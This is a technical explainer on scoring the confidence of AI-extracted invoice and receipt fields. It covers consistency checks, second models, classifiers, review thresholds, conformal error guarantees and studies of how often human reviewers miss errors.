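Software can also check that net plus tax equals the total. This catches wrong amounts that look plausible on their own. A misread total of 1,432.50 would be 50.00 too low, and the net amount returned as the total would be 247.08 too low. A failed check does not show which of the three amounts is wrong, so all three should go to review. The check can also pass when two errors cancel out, for example if the extractor returns 1,235.42 as both net and total, and 0.00 as tax.

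If the company applies the rule to the amount payable on this invoice, it accepts the wrong value and would reject the right one, because net plus tax is 1,482.50. The correct rule also subtracts the deposit, but it works only if the extractor returns the deposit. A blank deposit field could mean either that there was no deposit or that the extractor missed it.

The prompt can also weaken the check. To prevent confusion between amounts, Jin and colleagues told their models that the gross total equals net plus tax, and that the amount due often equals the gross total. But a model given the first rule could also change an unclear digit to satisfy it, and the second makes the mistake on this invoice more likely.

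### Finding the value on the page

An OCR system gives a separate reading of the page, and many pipelines already run one. Jin and colleagues convert the extracted value and the OCR text to the same format, then search the text for the value. If there is no match, the extractor may have misread or invented the value. If there are several matches, it is unclear which one the extractor used.

A match with text on the page is much weaker evidence that the value is right. In one set of advertising order forms, 97.9% of the values returned by one VLM appeared on the page, but only 63.3% were correct. At least a third of its answers therefore appeared on the page but were wrong, for example because they belonged to another field.

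A missing match can also be a false alarm. In the *VERDICT* tests, Harikrishnan P M and colleagues found no match for 688 of 1,263 values in one currency field because the extractor had rewritten the printed text. For example, an extractor might return "USD" where the page has only a dollar sign.

The position of the match provides more information. The bank's system finds the nearest word that could be a label, preferring one to the left on the same line, and measures the value's offset from it:

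$$z = \frac{\text{centre of value} - \text{centre of label}}{\text{height of label}}$$

Dividing by the label's height keeps $z$ the same at any scan size. The system then retrieves up to 50 earlier documents with text in similar places and compares $z$ with the field's usual position in them. On one broadcast confirmation, a VLM returned the print date from the footer with a stated confidence of 0.995. The footer is far from where issue dates usually appear, so the combined score for that date was only 0.083, while the correct date scored 0.943.

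This check probably would not catch the wrong total. If the supplier's earlier invoices had no deposits, the amount payable was always on the "Total" line, so 1,482.50 is in the usual place. The system also chooses the label by its position and ignores its wording, so it can't distinguish "Total" from "Balance due". A company could add its own rule that sends the amount payable to review whenever the OCR text contains words such as "deposit" or "balance due".

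### Image quality around the value

Once the software has located the value, it can measure how readable that part of the page is. Both Kumar and Jin et al. measure sharpness with the Laplacian, a filter that responds strongly to edges. Its responses vary more across sharp print than across blurred print. The bank's system also measures contrast, the amount of ink, and the height of the characters.

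Measuring image quality only in the region around the value is useful because a clear page can still have one smudged amount. But if the software can't find the value on the page, it has no region to measure, and the bank's system uses fixed default values instead. Image quality also doesn't show whether the extractor chose the right line, so a sharply printed 1,482.50 passes even if it came from the wrong one.

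### Agreement with a second model

A second model is useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Consensus Entropy*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that correct answers from 210 VLMs on a reading benchmark were very similar, while wrong answers varied. To sort 1,000 PDF pages into four bands of OCR quality, they then had a small VLM reread each page and measured its agreement with the original text. This method had an F1 score of 51.3 out of 100, compared with 36.1 when the same VLM judged the text directly. F1 combines how many cases a method finds with how many of its findings are right. But in the highest-quality band, which would contain most output from a good extractor, direct judging did better with two of the three VLMs tested.

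Models also make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

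Suppose an extractor makes 100 errors and a second model is also wrong on 50 of those fields. If the two models give the same wrong value in 60% of those 50 cases, 30 errors pass a check that accepts matching values. Two models may rarely misread an amount in the same way, because there are many ways to misread it. But an invoice has only a few amounts that could plausibly be confused with the right one, so two models that choose the wrong line may choose the same one more often.

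Models can also agree on text that isn't on the page. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, generated 781 images with misspelt words in scenes that suggested the normal spelling. The 15 models they tested replaced the printed word with the expected one in 8% to 59% of images. If two models do this on the same image, they agree on the wrong word. These rates don't apply directly to documents because the images were designed to mislead, but an unusual supplier name or product code could cause the same problem.

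When Cheng and colleagues cropped the images to show only the target text, GPT-5.2's replacement rate fell from 30% to 6%. A company could give its second model a crop around an account number or a name, but a tight crop around an amount payable would remove the other lines the model needs to choose the right amount. On this invoice, a second model that sees the whole page may still return 1,482.50, because "Total" is the usual label for the amount payable.

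### Repeated runs of the same model

Running the same model again finds errors only if its answer changes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on trivia and science questions, taking 15 extra samples for each. An error counted as self-consistent if all the samples gave the same wrong answer, and inconsistent otherwise. A standard measure of disagreement between samples detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent errors with only 0.36 to 0.54. In these tests, larger models made fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If this also holds for extractors, repeated runs will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

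A different model may still help with these errors. A larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the first model made a self-consistent error. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 60% in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, because it includes questions that the larger model answered correctly, while the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong.

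On financial documents, Jin and colleagues got AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.73 from agreement across five runs. Agreement did better than stated confidence in only two of six comparisons. A company that can pay for one extra call per document will therefore probably learn more from a different model than from another run of the same one. On this invoice, the extractor reads the text correctly but picks the wrong amount as payable, so every run may return 1,482.50.

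### Combining the evidence into one probability

A small classifier can learn how much weight to give each check. The company turns each labelled field into a row of numbers that records the results of checks such as whether the OCR text contains the value, how sharp the region is and whether a second model agrees. The label is 1 if the extracted value is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Kumar and Jin and colleagues both use gradient-boosted decision trees for this. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a number, and training adds trees one at a time to reduce the errors that remain. The probability of being correct is

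$$p = \sigma\Bigl(F_0 + \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k(x)\Bigr)$$

where $x$ is the evidence for one field, $h_k(x)$ is the number from tree $k$, $\eta$ is a small constant that limits the effect of each tree, $F_0$ is a starting value and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The bank's classifier has 200 trees.

Suppose the starting value is 1.1, a probability of 0.75. If the trees add a total of 0.9 because the amount appears once in the OCR text and subtract 1.6 because the second model disagrees, the sum is 0.4 and the probability is 0.60. Unlike the minimum rule, adding the contributions lets strong evidence from one check make up for weak evidence from another. Trees can also learn combinations, such as an OCR match being weaker evidence when the same amount appears in several places.

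The classifier can learn only from differences that appear in its inputs. The wrong total has the right format and appears in the usual place in sharp print, and a second model may agree with it. Unless an input reflects the deposit, the classifier will probably give the wrong total a high score.

Three companies have published preprints testing their own systems for combining evidence in this way, and a workshop accepted a shorter version of Kumar's. All three preprints use DocILE invoices, so they are not fully independent. Their scores are not directly comparable because they use different extractors, fields and matching rules.

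### ExtractConf: two readings by one model

ExtractConf, which Kumar of Perfios Software Solutions published in June 2026, has GPT-4o read each invoice with two different prompts. The first asks the model to fill in each field, so it may invent a value for one that is missing. The second asks it to scan the whole document and list what it finds, so it may overlook a value but is less likely to invent one. If only the first prompt produces a purchase order number, that number deserves less trust.

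The classifier combines 40 signals, including how well the two readings agree, how far apart their sources are on the page, OCR quality and token probabilities. Kumar trained it on 1,072 fields and tested it on 267:

| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token log-probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement across five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Classifier using token probabilities | 0.880 | 0.180 |
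| Classifier using OCR signals | 0.896 | 0.197 |
| Classifier using all 40 signals | 0.928 | 0.199 |
| All 40 signals, after isotonic regression | 0.926 | 0.034 |

Training a classifier on token probabilities, before adding any OCR or agreement signals, raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.880, nearly 80% of the total gain. The classifier used several statistics, such as the minimum and the spread, while the simple score used only the mean. It also took the field type as an input, so it could learn that some types are wrong more often. A company with access to log-probabilities could therefore try this before paying for a second reading.

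Kumar concludes that OCR signals are better than token probabilities, but the test is too small to show this. It has only about 71 wrong fields, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02, which is larger than the 0.016 difference between the two classifiers.

The system also worked fairly well on receipts without retraining, with an AUROC of 0.858 on 828 fields. Its calibration did not carry over, with an ECE of 0.237 before Kumar fitted a correction to labelled receipts and 0.025 after. Kumar suggests that about 165 labelled fields are enough for this correction, but used five-fold cross-validation, which normally fits each correction to about 660 of the 828 fields and tests it on the other 165 or so.

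### The OCBC study: legibility, layout and rules

Jin and colleagues' system, published in September 2026, combines 34 signals in three groups: whether the value is legible, whether it is where the field usually appears, and whether it satisfies rules and agrees with a second VLM. If the two VLMs disagree, the system keeps the value with the higher combined score. The table gives the share of fields each method could accept automatically with an error rate of at most 10%. Where a cell has two figures, they are for Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

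| Documents | Stated confidence | Combined score | Combined score, choosing between both VLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 1.6%, 0.1% | 39.3%, 42.6% | 49.4% |
| Synthetic invoices | 0.1%, 7.0% | 66.3%, 70.5% | 72.3% |
| Advertising order forms | 2.9%, 0.1% | 60.5%, 66.9% | 70.8% |

On the synthetic invoices, the combined score was nearly as good as a perfect ranking. Gemini was right on 63.9% of those fields, so even a perfect ranking could have accepted only 71% of them at a 10% error rate. Choosing between the VLMs can exceed that limit because it replaces some wrong values with right ones.

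An error rate of 10% is too high for most payments. At 5%, the system with both VLMs could accept 68.4% of the synthetic invoice fields but only 28.1% of the real ones.

The extractors were also unusually inaccurate, with 52% to 64% of fields correct. A company whose extractor gets 95% right has fewer errors to find, and they may be harder to recognize. The results also depend on familiar layouts. For each test, the system could search hundreds or thousands of documents from the same collection, and the strongest signal was how many similar ones it found. The team acknowledges that this group of signals adds little for a new layout, and says the system should send those documents to a person. New layouts may be uncommon at a bank that processes the same forms repeatedly, but a company that often takes on new suppliers would have more to review.

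### VERDICT: separate scores for the value and its location

*VERDICT* (Harikrishnan P M and colleagues at Quantiphi, October 2026) uses a small open-weight VLM to draw a box around the evidence for each value that an existing extractor returned. A small neural network then estimates the probability that the value is right and the probability that the box is in the right place. The network's inputs are the VLM's token probabilities and internal activations, visual features of the box, and a comparison between the extracted value and the OCR text inside the box.

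Separate scores are useful because a correct value can have the wrong box. A reviewer who sees only that box might reject the value or waste time searching the page. The table gives AUROCs after the team had trained the VLM to locate evidence:

| Score and signals used | Invoices and business forms | Shareholder notices | Registration forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, all signals | 0.940 | 0.611 | 0.783 |
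| Value, token probabilities and OCR | 0.906 | 0.614 | 0.769 |
| Location, all signals | 0.867 | 0.636 | 0.739 |
| Location, token probabilities and OCR | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.765 |

The system had trained on documents like those in the first column but not on the other two types, and both scores performed much worse on the new documents. On the shareholder notices, a gate that accepted fields with a value score of at least 0.90 would have passed only about a third of them, and 18% of those would still have been wrong, compared with 23% of all fields.

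The VLM's internal activations helped on familiar documents but made the location score worse on new ones. The activations on new documents still contained useful information, but the pattern that indicated a correct location had changed. A simple model fitted to one set of activations from familiar documents had an AUROC of 0.493 on the shareholder notices. When the team refitted it with labels from those notices, its AUROC rose to 0.911. Comparing the value with OCR text was more reliable across document types, so it is a safer choice for a company with no labels for a new type.

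Labelling a small number of new documents restored much of the location score but not always the value score:

| Documents | Fields labelled | Location AUROC, before and after | Value AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder notices | 117 | 0.641, 0.905 | 0.605, 0.799 |
| Registration forms | 124 | 0.675, 0.829 | 0.841, 0.745 |

On the registration forms, retraining with these labels made the value score worse. Even with 358 labelled fields, its AUROC was only 0.769, possibly because the extractor was right on 86% of these fields, so 124 labels would include only about 17 errors to learn from. A company should therefore test the two scores separately after retraining and keep the old version of either score that got worse.

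Harikrishnan P M and colleagues also found that the value score was worse for fields with a similar field in the same schema, such as a second date or name. Its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.13 lower in all six comparisons. The total and the balance due are such a pair, so the system may be least reliable for errors like the one on this invoice.

### Should an extractor assign confidence at all?

A pipeline with several extractors needs one scale for their scores. Paxman, a software project whose components propose values for fields, solves this by not letting those components score their own answers. According to Paxman's design decision record *ADR-0005* (2026), each component returns a value, references to its evidence and diagnostic information. A separate part, the Reconciler, compares the evidence and assigns every confidence score.

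Paxman's developers considered letting each component score itself and choosing the value with the highest score, but rejected this because each component would calibrate its scores differently. For example, an OCR system that usually scores 0.99 would beat a more accurate VLM that usually scores 0.90. To prevent self-scoring, Paxman gives components no confidence field. It also tests that the same evidence always gives the same score, and that better evidence never lowers it. Gradient-boosted trees can fail the second test unless developers constrain them.

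The record gives reasons for this design but no measurements, and it lists the loss of self-assessment as a drawback. That loss could matter, since token probabilities were very useful in Kumar's tests once a classifier had learned to interpret them. A company could keep them by having the extractor return raw log-probabilities as evidence for a separate classifier to interpret.

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings* makes a related distinction for AI agents, systems that can take actions. AWS considers an agent's own confidence useful when a person is checking whether its recommendation is correct, but less useful when the person is deciding whether to allow a high-risk action, because the agent would not have proposed an action it had rated as wrong. For high-risk actions, AWS recommends signals from independent systems, such as policy checks and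 detection of unusual behaviour.

In an invoice pipeline, a low confidence score on the amount can be a reason for a reviewer to check it again, but a high score should not be enough to approve the payment. The company's records provide better evidence for approval. For example, if the proposed payment is 1,482.50 and the ledger shows a deposit of 300.00 against the order, the software can calculate that the balance is 1,182.50 and stop the payment.

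The wrong total still gets through if nobody recorded the deposit or linked it to the order. A fraudulent invoice may also pass every check on the page, because the extractor can read it perfectly and the criminal's IBAN can be valid. To stop that payment, the company has to compare the IBAN with the account it has on file for the supplier.

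## Where should the threshold for human review sit?

A company that has a score for each field still has to decide which fields a person should check. It can calculate the threshold from the costs of reviews and errors, or it can set a maximum error rate for accepted fields and use labelled data to find a threshold that meets it.

### Weighing a review against an error

Suppose a review costs $R$, an error that gets into the accounts costs $E$, and reviewers miss a share $m$ of the errors they see. If a field has a probability $p$ of being right, accepting it costs $(1-p)E$ on average. Reviewing it costs $R + m(1-p)E$, because some errors get past the reviewer. Accepting is cheaper when $(1-p)E$ is less than $R + m(1-p)E$, which simplifies to

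$$p > 1 - \frac{R}{(1-m)E}$$

If a review costs \$0.50, an error costs \$40 and reviewers miss 10% of errors, the threshold is 1 − 0.50/36, or about 0.986.

A field with a calibrated score of 0.99 should therefore skip review, because accepting it costs \$0.40 on average and reviewing it costs \$0.54. But if fields that score 0.99 are right only 93% of the time, accepting one costs \$2.80 on average and reviewing it costs \$0.78, so the company loses about \$2 on each one it accepts. If its scores are not calibrated, the company can set the threshold at the raw score at which 98.6% of labelled fields are correct.

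Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, trace this reasoning to a 1970 paper by Chow on classifiers that may decline to answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives Chow's rule as a formula. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining to answer costs $c(x)$, the classifier should decline when

$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \le 1 - c(x)$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ for input $x$. The invoice rule has the same form, with $c = R/((1-m)E)$, or about 0.014. The cost can differ from one input to the next, so each field can have its own threshold.

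### Setting an error budget

A company may know what a reviewer's time costs but be unable to put a price on the damage a wrong payment does to its relationship with a supplier. In that case, it can set an error budget, the highest error rate it will tolerate among accepted fields, and accept as many fields as the budget allows. If it has a fixed number of reviewers, it can instead look for the lowest error rate at the coverage those reviewers can support.

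Franc and colleagues prove that the cost rule, the error budget and the fixed coverage all lead to the same kind of gate, which accepts a field if its probability of error is below some cut-off. The cut-offs can still differ. Suppose the company has a budget of 2% and 2,000 labelled fields that it did not use to fit the score:

| Threshold | Fields accepted | Errors | Error rate | Add-one rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
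| 0.99 | 500 | 4 | 0.80% | 1.00% |
| 0.97 | 900 | 14 | 1.56% | 1.66% |
| 0.95 | 1,200 | 24 | 2.00% | 2.08% |
| 0.90 | 1,500 | 45 | 3.00% | 3.06% |

The simplest method is to choose the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate within the budget. Here that threshold is 0.95. This leaves no margin for chance, and another sample could easily have had 30 errors instead of 24.

The add-one rule is slightly stricter. It counts one extra accepted field and assumes that this field is wrong:

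$$\tau = \min\left\{t : \frac{1 + \text{errors among fields scoring at least } t}{1 + \text{fields scoring at least } t} \le \alpha\right\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the budget and $\tau$ is the chosen threshold. In the example, the rule gives $\tau = 0.97$. The extra error matters most in small samples. If all ten fields accepted at a threshold are correct, the measured error rate is zero but the add-one rate is 9.1%. If no threshold qualifies, every field goes to review.

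A gate can meet an error budget and still accept fields that are worth reviewing. The 400 fields that score between 0.97 and 0.99 include ten errors, a rate of 2.5%. They pass under the 2% budget only because the more accurate fields above 0.99 bring down the average error rate. At the costs in the earlier example, reviewing these 400 fields would cost \$200 and catch about nine errors, which would save \$360, so the cost rule sends them to a person.

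### Does the add-one rule keep to the budget?

Gurram states that the add-one rule keeps the average error rate within the budget if the labelled fields and new fields are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) supports a weaker claim. It proves that this kind of rule works for losses that can only fall as the threshold gets stricter, and shows by example that it can fail badly for others.

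Raising the threshold can increase the error rate among accepted fields. If a gate accepts 100 fields with two errors and a higher threshold removes 50 correct ones, the error rate goes from 2% to 4%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the lowest threshold within the error budget can still work well if removing one labelled field hardly changes that threshold. Suppose the largest such change averages five places in the ranking of 2,000 fields. With a 2% budget, errors beyond the budget then amount to at most about 0.5% of all fields. If the gate accepts 60% of fields, that is 0.8% of the accepted fields. The paper's corollary leaves out this last conversion. The excess tends to be small when the score ranks fields well, because the error rate then crosses the budget only once.

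A company can avoid this complication by limiting errors as a share of all the fields it processes. Raising the threshold can't increase the number of accepted errors, so the add-one rule gives an exact guarantee on average. In the example, the denominator becomes 2,001 for every threshold, and 0.95 now qualifies with a rate of 1.25%. But a poor gate can still meet this kind of limit. If a gate accepts a tenth of all fields and 15% of those are wrong, the errors are only 1.5% of all fields.

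### Control with a stated probability

Even with an exact guarantee on the average error rate, a particular threshold can exceed the error budget. If many companies each labelled a sample and set a threshold this way, their average error rate would be within the budget, but perhaps half of them would exceed it. Each company uses only one threshold, so it may want to limit the chance that its own error rate is over budget.

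Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, provide a method for this. The company chooses a budget $\alpha$ and an acceptable probability of failure $\delta$, such as 10%. The method then treats each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test:

1. Assume that the threshold's true error rate is above the budget.
2. Calculate how likely the labelled sample would be to contain so few errors if the true rate were exactly at the budget. For $k$ errors among $n$ accepted fields, this is the binomial probability $P(\mathrm{Bin}(n, \alpha) \le k)$.
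3. Keep the threshold if that probability is low enough, after allowing for the number of thresholds tested.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every threshold that passes has a true error rate within the budget, so the company can use the lowest one.

In the example, if the true error rate is 2%, the probability of four or fewer errors among 500 fields is 0.028, and the probability of 14 or fewer among 900 is 0.205. The simplest way to account for testing four thresholds is to divide $\delta$ by four, which requires a probability of 0.025 or less. No threshold passes, so the company has to review everything.

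Fixed-sequence testing is less wasteful. The company orders the tests before looking at the data, usually from the strictest threshold down, and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 10%. Here 0.99 passes and 0.97 fails, so the gate uses 0.99. Coverage is 25%, compared with 45% under the add-one rule.

The sequence has to start at a threshold that accepts enough fields. With a budget of 2%, even a sample with no errors needs at least 114 accepted fields to pass at the 10% level. If the company starts at 0.999 and only 50 fields score that high, the first test fails, the sequence ends, and the company never tests the lower threshold that would have passed.

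### What the guarantees cost on real receipts

Gurram applied these methods to 13,859 fields from 800 receipts in CORD, a public collection. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted the values from OCR text without seeing the images, so the study does not test how well a VLM reads a page. Only 49.0% of the fields were correct, so with a budget of 10%, even a perfect ranking could have accepted only about 54% of all fields. Gurram split the receipts in half 40 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring the error rate on the other.

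Three problems made the add-one rule less reliable than it looked. First, errors clustered by receipt, which cut the effective sample size roughly in half. On an earlier set of 6,901 fields, the rule's average error rate was 10.5%, only slightly too high, but clustering made results vary more from split to split, and the rule exceeded its error budget in half of them.

Fitting the score and setting the threshold on the same fields caused a bigger problem. A classifier built from decision trees appeared to allow 41.6% coverage, but its error rate on new receipts was 12.7% and exceeded the budget in 95% of splits. When Gurram fitted the classifier on some receipts and set the threshold on others, coverage fell to 26.6% and the error rate to 9.2%. A simpler model with five inputs hardly had this problem, so a company could miss the mistake until it switched to a more flexible classifier.

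Tied scores were the remaining problem. During one run, the software skipped checking whether the source text supported each value and recorded a zero for every field. Without that input, many fields had identical scores. A gate has to accept or reject tied fields together, and the smallest group it could accept contained 245 fields with an error rate of 11.4%, above the allowed rate. To confirm the cause, Gurram set the same input to zero in the earlier data. The number of distinct scores fell from 1,702 to 257, and the coverage that Learn then Test could guarantee fell from 3.0% to 0.1%.

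Ties are common when models state their own confidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 13 different values in Gurram's tests. The gate described by Franc and colleagues can resolve a tie at the cut-off by accepting a random share of the tied fields, but an auditor may find it hard to accept that identical cases were treated differently.

With these problems corrected as far as possible, Gurram compared several levels of guarantee, all with a budget of 10%:

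| Guarantee | Coverage | Error rate among accepted fields | Splits over budget, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 19 |
| With 90% probability, if errors are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 1 |
| With 90% probability, after reducing the sample size for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0 |
| With 90% probability, if only the receipts are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0 |

The average result is within budget, but almost half the splits exceeded it. A company that promises its auditors an error rate below 10% would need one of the stronger guarantees.

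The strictest guarantee is the only one whose assumptions fit how errors occur in documents, but it is barely usable. No threshold met it in 19 of the 40 splits. In the other 21, it allowed about 11% of fields to be accepted, with an error rate of 3.8%. It also limits the average error rate per receipt, so a receipt with two accepted fields counts as much as one with 30.

The drop in coverage from 31.8% to 6.0% overstates the effect of requiring more certainty, because the on-average result (31.8%) used the decision trees, while the others used the simpler model with separate thresholds for three groups of fields. However, the strictest test fitted the simpler model on the same receipts it used to set the threshold. Using separate receipts reduced coverage from 6.0% to 0.6%, mainly because each step then had fewer receipts.

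The results also depend heavily on the extractor. On a set of forms where 67.6% of fields were correct, the average rule accepted 49.1% of fields and Learn then Test accepted 28.0%, assuming independent errors. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-14B read the CORD receipts, the average rule still stayed within budget at about 15% to 17% coverage, but the rules with stronger guarantees accepted almost nothing.

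An extractor that is right on 95% of fields would meet a 10% error budget without any gate. A company with such an extractor would want a much lower budget, and a lower budget requires more labelled documents. Even on Gurram's receipts, lowering the budget to 5% reduced coverage under the average rule to about 12%.

### Stricter thresholds for critical fields

A wrong reference number may cost a few minutes, while a wrong bank account can cost the whole payment. The cost rule turns these differences into separate thresholds. The table keeps the review cost at \$0.50 and the miss rate at 10%, with invented error costs:

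| Field | Cost of an error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's reference | \$2 | 0.722 |
| Invoice date | \$5 | 0.889 |
| Amount payable | \$40 | 0.986 |
| Supplier's bank account | \$5,000 | 0.9999 |

The threshold for the bank account is too high for most companies to verify. By the rule of three, they would need about 27,000 independent fields without an error to show that accounts above it are accurate enough. A more practical approach is to have a person check every new account, or to accept an account automatically only if it matches the one on file.

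The cost of a wrong amount also depends on the size of the payment, so a company may want a stricter threshold for large invoices. It is safer to set that threshold by the value of the purchase order than by the extracted amount. If the extractor reads 148,250.00 as 1,482.50, a rule based on the extracted amount would apply the lenient threshold to a large invoice.

Separate thresholds can help even if every error costs the same. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a threshold for each class. In the earlier reliability table, for example, a single threshold would let the accurate dates make up for the much less accurate invoice totals.

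Setting a separate threshold for each group leaves fewer labelled examples for choosing each one. Gurram sorted values into three groups by how well the software could match each one to a place on the receipt. Separate thresholds for these groups raised guaranteed coverage on the receipts from 9–10% to 17.1%. On the forms, where a single threshold already worked well, they reduced coverage from 28.0% to 14.9%. Separate thresholds also tended to make results worse when the score came from decision trees that already used the field type as an input.

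That finding applies when every group has the same error budget. If errors in one type of field cost a hundred times more, the company needs a separate limit for that type, even if overall coverage falls. It should also check whether the stated probability applies to each group separately or to all of them together. Gurram's 90% applied to each of the three groups separately, so the chance that all three were within budget could have been as low as 70%. Requiring 90% for all three together reduced coverage from 17.1% to 16.0%.

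### Using sets of possible labels

Conformal prediction is another way to choose fields for review. It produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, rather than a single answer with a score. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Rombach and Mehdiyev (2026) applied it to models that label each piece of text in photographs of shop and restaurant receipts as a total, a subtotal, a date and so on.

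The method needs labelled receipts that the model did not train on. For each piece of text on them, the software records the logit the model gave the correct label. It then finds the cut-off that 98% of those logits reach. On a new receipt, the set contains every label whose logit reaches that cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 3 and, for the amount 1,482.50, the model outputs logits of 7 for "total", 4 for "subtotal" and 1 for "tax". The set contains "total" and "subtotal", so a person should decide between them. If the logit for "subtotal" were 2, the set would contain only "total" and the pipeline could accept the label.

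Rombach and Mehdiyev set the cut-off with 100 receipts and tested it on 472 others. The set of predicted labels contained one label in 70% of cases and two in another 24%. Single labels were correct 98.3% of the time. Sets with several labels often combined product prices, subtotals and totals, which are also easy to confuse on an invoice.

The guarantee is that the sets contain the right label 98% of the time over all the text. It does not cover sets with one label separately, so the 98.3% is only a measured result. The guarantee also does not hold for each type of field. The sets contained the right label for 99.5% of product prices but only 94.0% of subtotals and 93.1% of tips. Setting a separate cut-off for each label could correct this, but rare labels such as tips provide few examples to set it with.

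Raising the required probability quickly makes the sets useless for routing. At 99%, only 8.4% of the sets had a single label. At 99.5%, none did, and the average set had about 12 labels. The method also starts from text that an OCR system has already read, so a set with one label does not show that the digits are right. A VLM that writes its own values has no fixed list of labels, so a company would need a different way to generate the candidates.

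### From fields to whole documents

A whole invoice is less likely to be right than any one of its fields, as the first section showed. With 20 fields that are each right 99% of the time and independent errors, the chance that the whole invoice is correct is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

so almost one invoice in five contains a mistake. To get 99% of invoices fully correct, the company would need about 99.95% accuracy per field.

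Errors often cluster in the same documents, which leaves more documents without any. With 99% field accuracy and 20 fields per invoice, the share of fully correct invoices can range from 80%, if every error falls on a different invoice, to 99%, if the errors fall on as few invoices as possible.

Accuracy per word can be much higher than accuracy per document. On the receipts, the model that Rombach and Mehdiyev examined most closely had an average F1 score of 0.92, but it labelled every word correctly on only 24% of them. Even with sets of labels, at least one set left out the right label on 41% of receipts. The receipts averaged 40 words, and at that length, an independent 2% chance of a miss on each word would affect about 55% of receipts.

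An error budget for accepted fields also leaves out errors in the fields that people review. Suppose the gate accepts 16 of the invoice's 20 fields, and 99% of accepted fields are correct. The other four fields are right 70% of the time before review, and reviewers correct 90% of the errors, which raises accuracy on those fields to 97%. The chance that the whole invoice is correct is then $0.99^{16} \times 0.97^4$, or about 75%.

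A threshold that most fields pass may still not save much work. If an invoice has 20 fields and each has a 95% chance of passing, independently of the others, only 36% of invoices pass without a person opening them. A company can raise that share by leaving out fields that nobody uses, since each extra field can send the invoice to review.

Checking another field costs less once a reviewer has the invoice open. If the cost falls from \$0.50 to \$0.10, the threshold for a \$40 error rises from 0.986 to 0.997. An amount that scores 0.99 should then pass if nobody otherwise needs to open the invoice, but be checked if a reviewer already has it open.

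## How can the review gate fail, and how is it kept reliable?

The cost calculations in the previous section assumed that reviewers miss 10% of the errors in the fields they check. If they miss a larger share, more wrong values reach the accounts, even when the gate sends the right fields to a person. The gate itself can also stop working well after a busy month, an outage or a model upgrade.

### How often do reviewers miss errors?

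Research on face matching gives some idea of how often human reviewers make mistakes. In this task, a person decides whether two photographs show the same face, sometimes with a suggestion from software. Adelaide University's *Checking it twice* puts the average error rate without software at 10% to 30% in laboratory studies.

In the first of three experiments in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 94 members of the public judged 192 pairs of faces. For three-quarters of the pairs, they saw a "match" or "mismatch" from a program that was right about 93% of the time. When the program was wrong, participants scored 19 percentage points lower than when it was right, and lower than they did without it. The photographs may explain part of the drop, because the program was wrong on only 14 pairs, which people may also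 find difficult. As a group, participants with the program did no better than the program alone, although 30 to 40 of the 94 did, depending on the condition.

The team also told participants that the program was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. These descriptions made no significant difference, so a notice on the review screen saying that the extractor can be wrong would probably not help much.

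Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Fysh and Bindemann told participants to ignore the software's suggestions, but the suggestions still influenced them. After a round in which every suggestion was right, participants relied on the software more and made more mistakes when it was wrong. Reviewers who audit accepted fields also see long runs of correct values, with 99 correct values for every wrong one if 1% of the fields are wrong.

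The second experiment tested whether people miss mismatches more often when they are rare. Its 78 participants saw blocks of 40 pairs in which 50%, 10% or 5% showed different people. Overall performance did not change significantly, but participants leaned towards answering "match" when mismatches were rare. The 5% block contained only two mismatches, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Papesh and Goldinger, however, found in 2014 that people were worse at detecting rare mismatches. In an invoice queue, the same tendency would lead reviewers to approve values out of habit.

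Reviewers also differ in ability. Dobolyi and four co-authors (2026) gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test and compared their judgements with those of six face-recognition systems. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake* (2026) reports that ability varied widely and that people with higher scores judged similarity more like the software did. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are*, these high scorers agreed with the software at least 15% more often. That agreement does not show how often they would catch the software's mistakes. If the best reviewers judge faces much as the software does, they may make some of the same mistakes. Dobolyi advises getting "a measure of how good a person is at this task".

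Trained specialists can make review more accurate. Biometric Update's *Researchers find combination of human experts and algorithms most accurate* describes a study in which experts working with software beat the best software alone. According to the University of Maryland, 57 of the study's 184 participants were forensic facial examiners, who have the highest level of professional training. Experience alone may not be enough, since Kokje and colleagues cite evidence that passport officers are not necessarily better than other people at matching faces.

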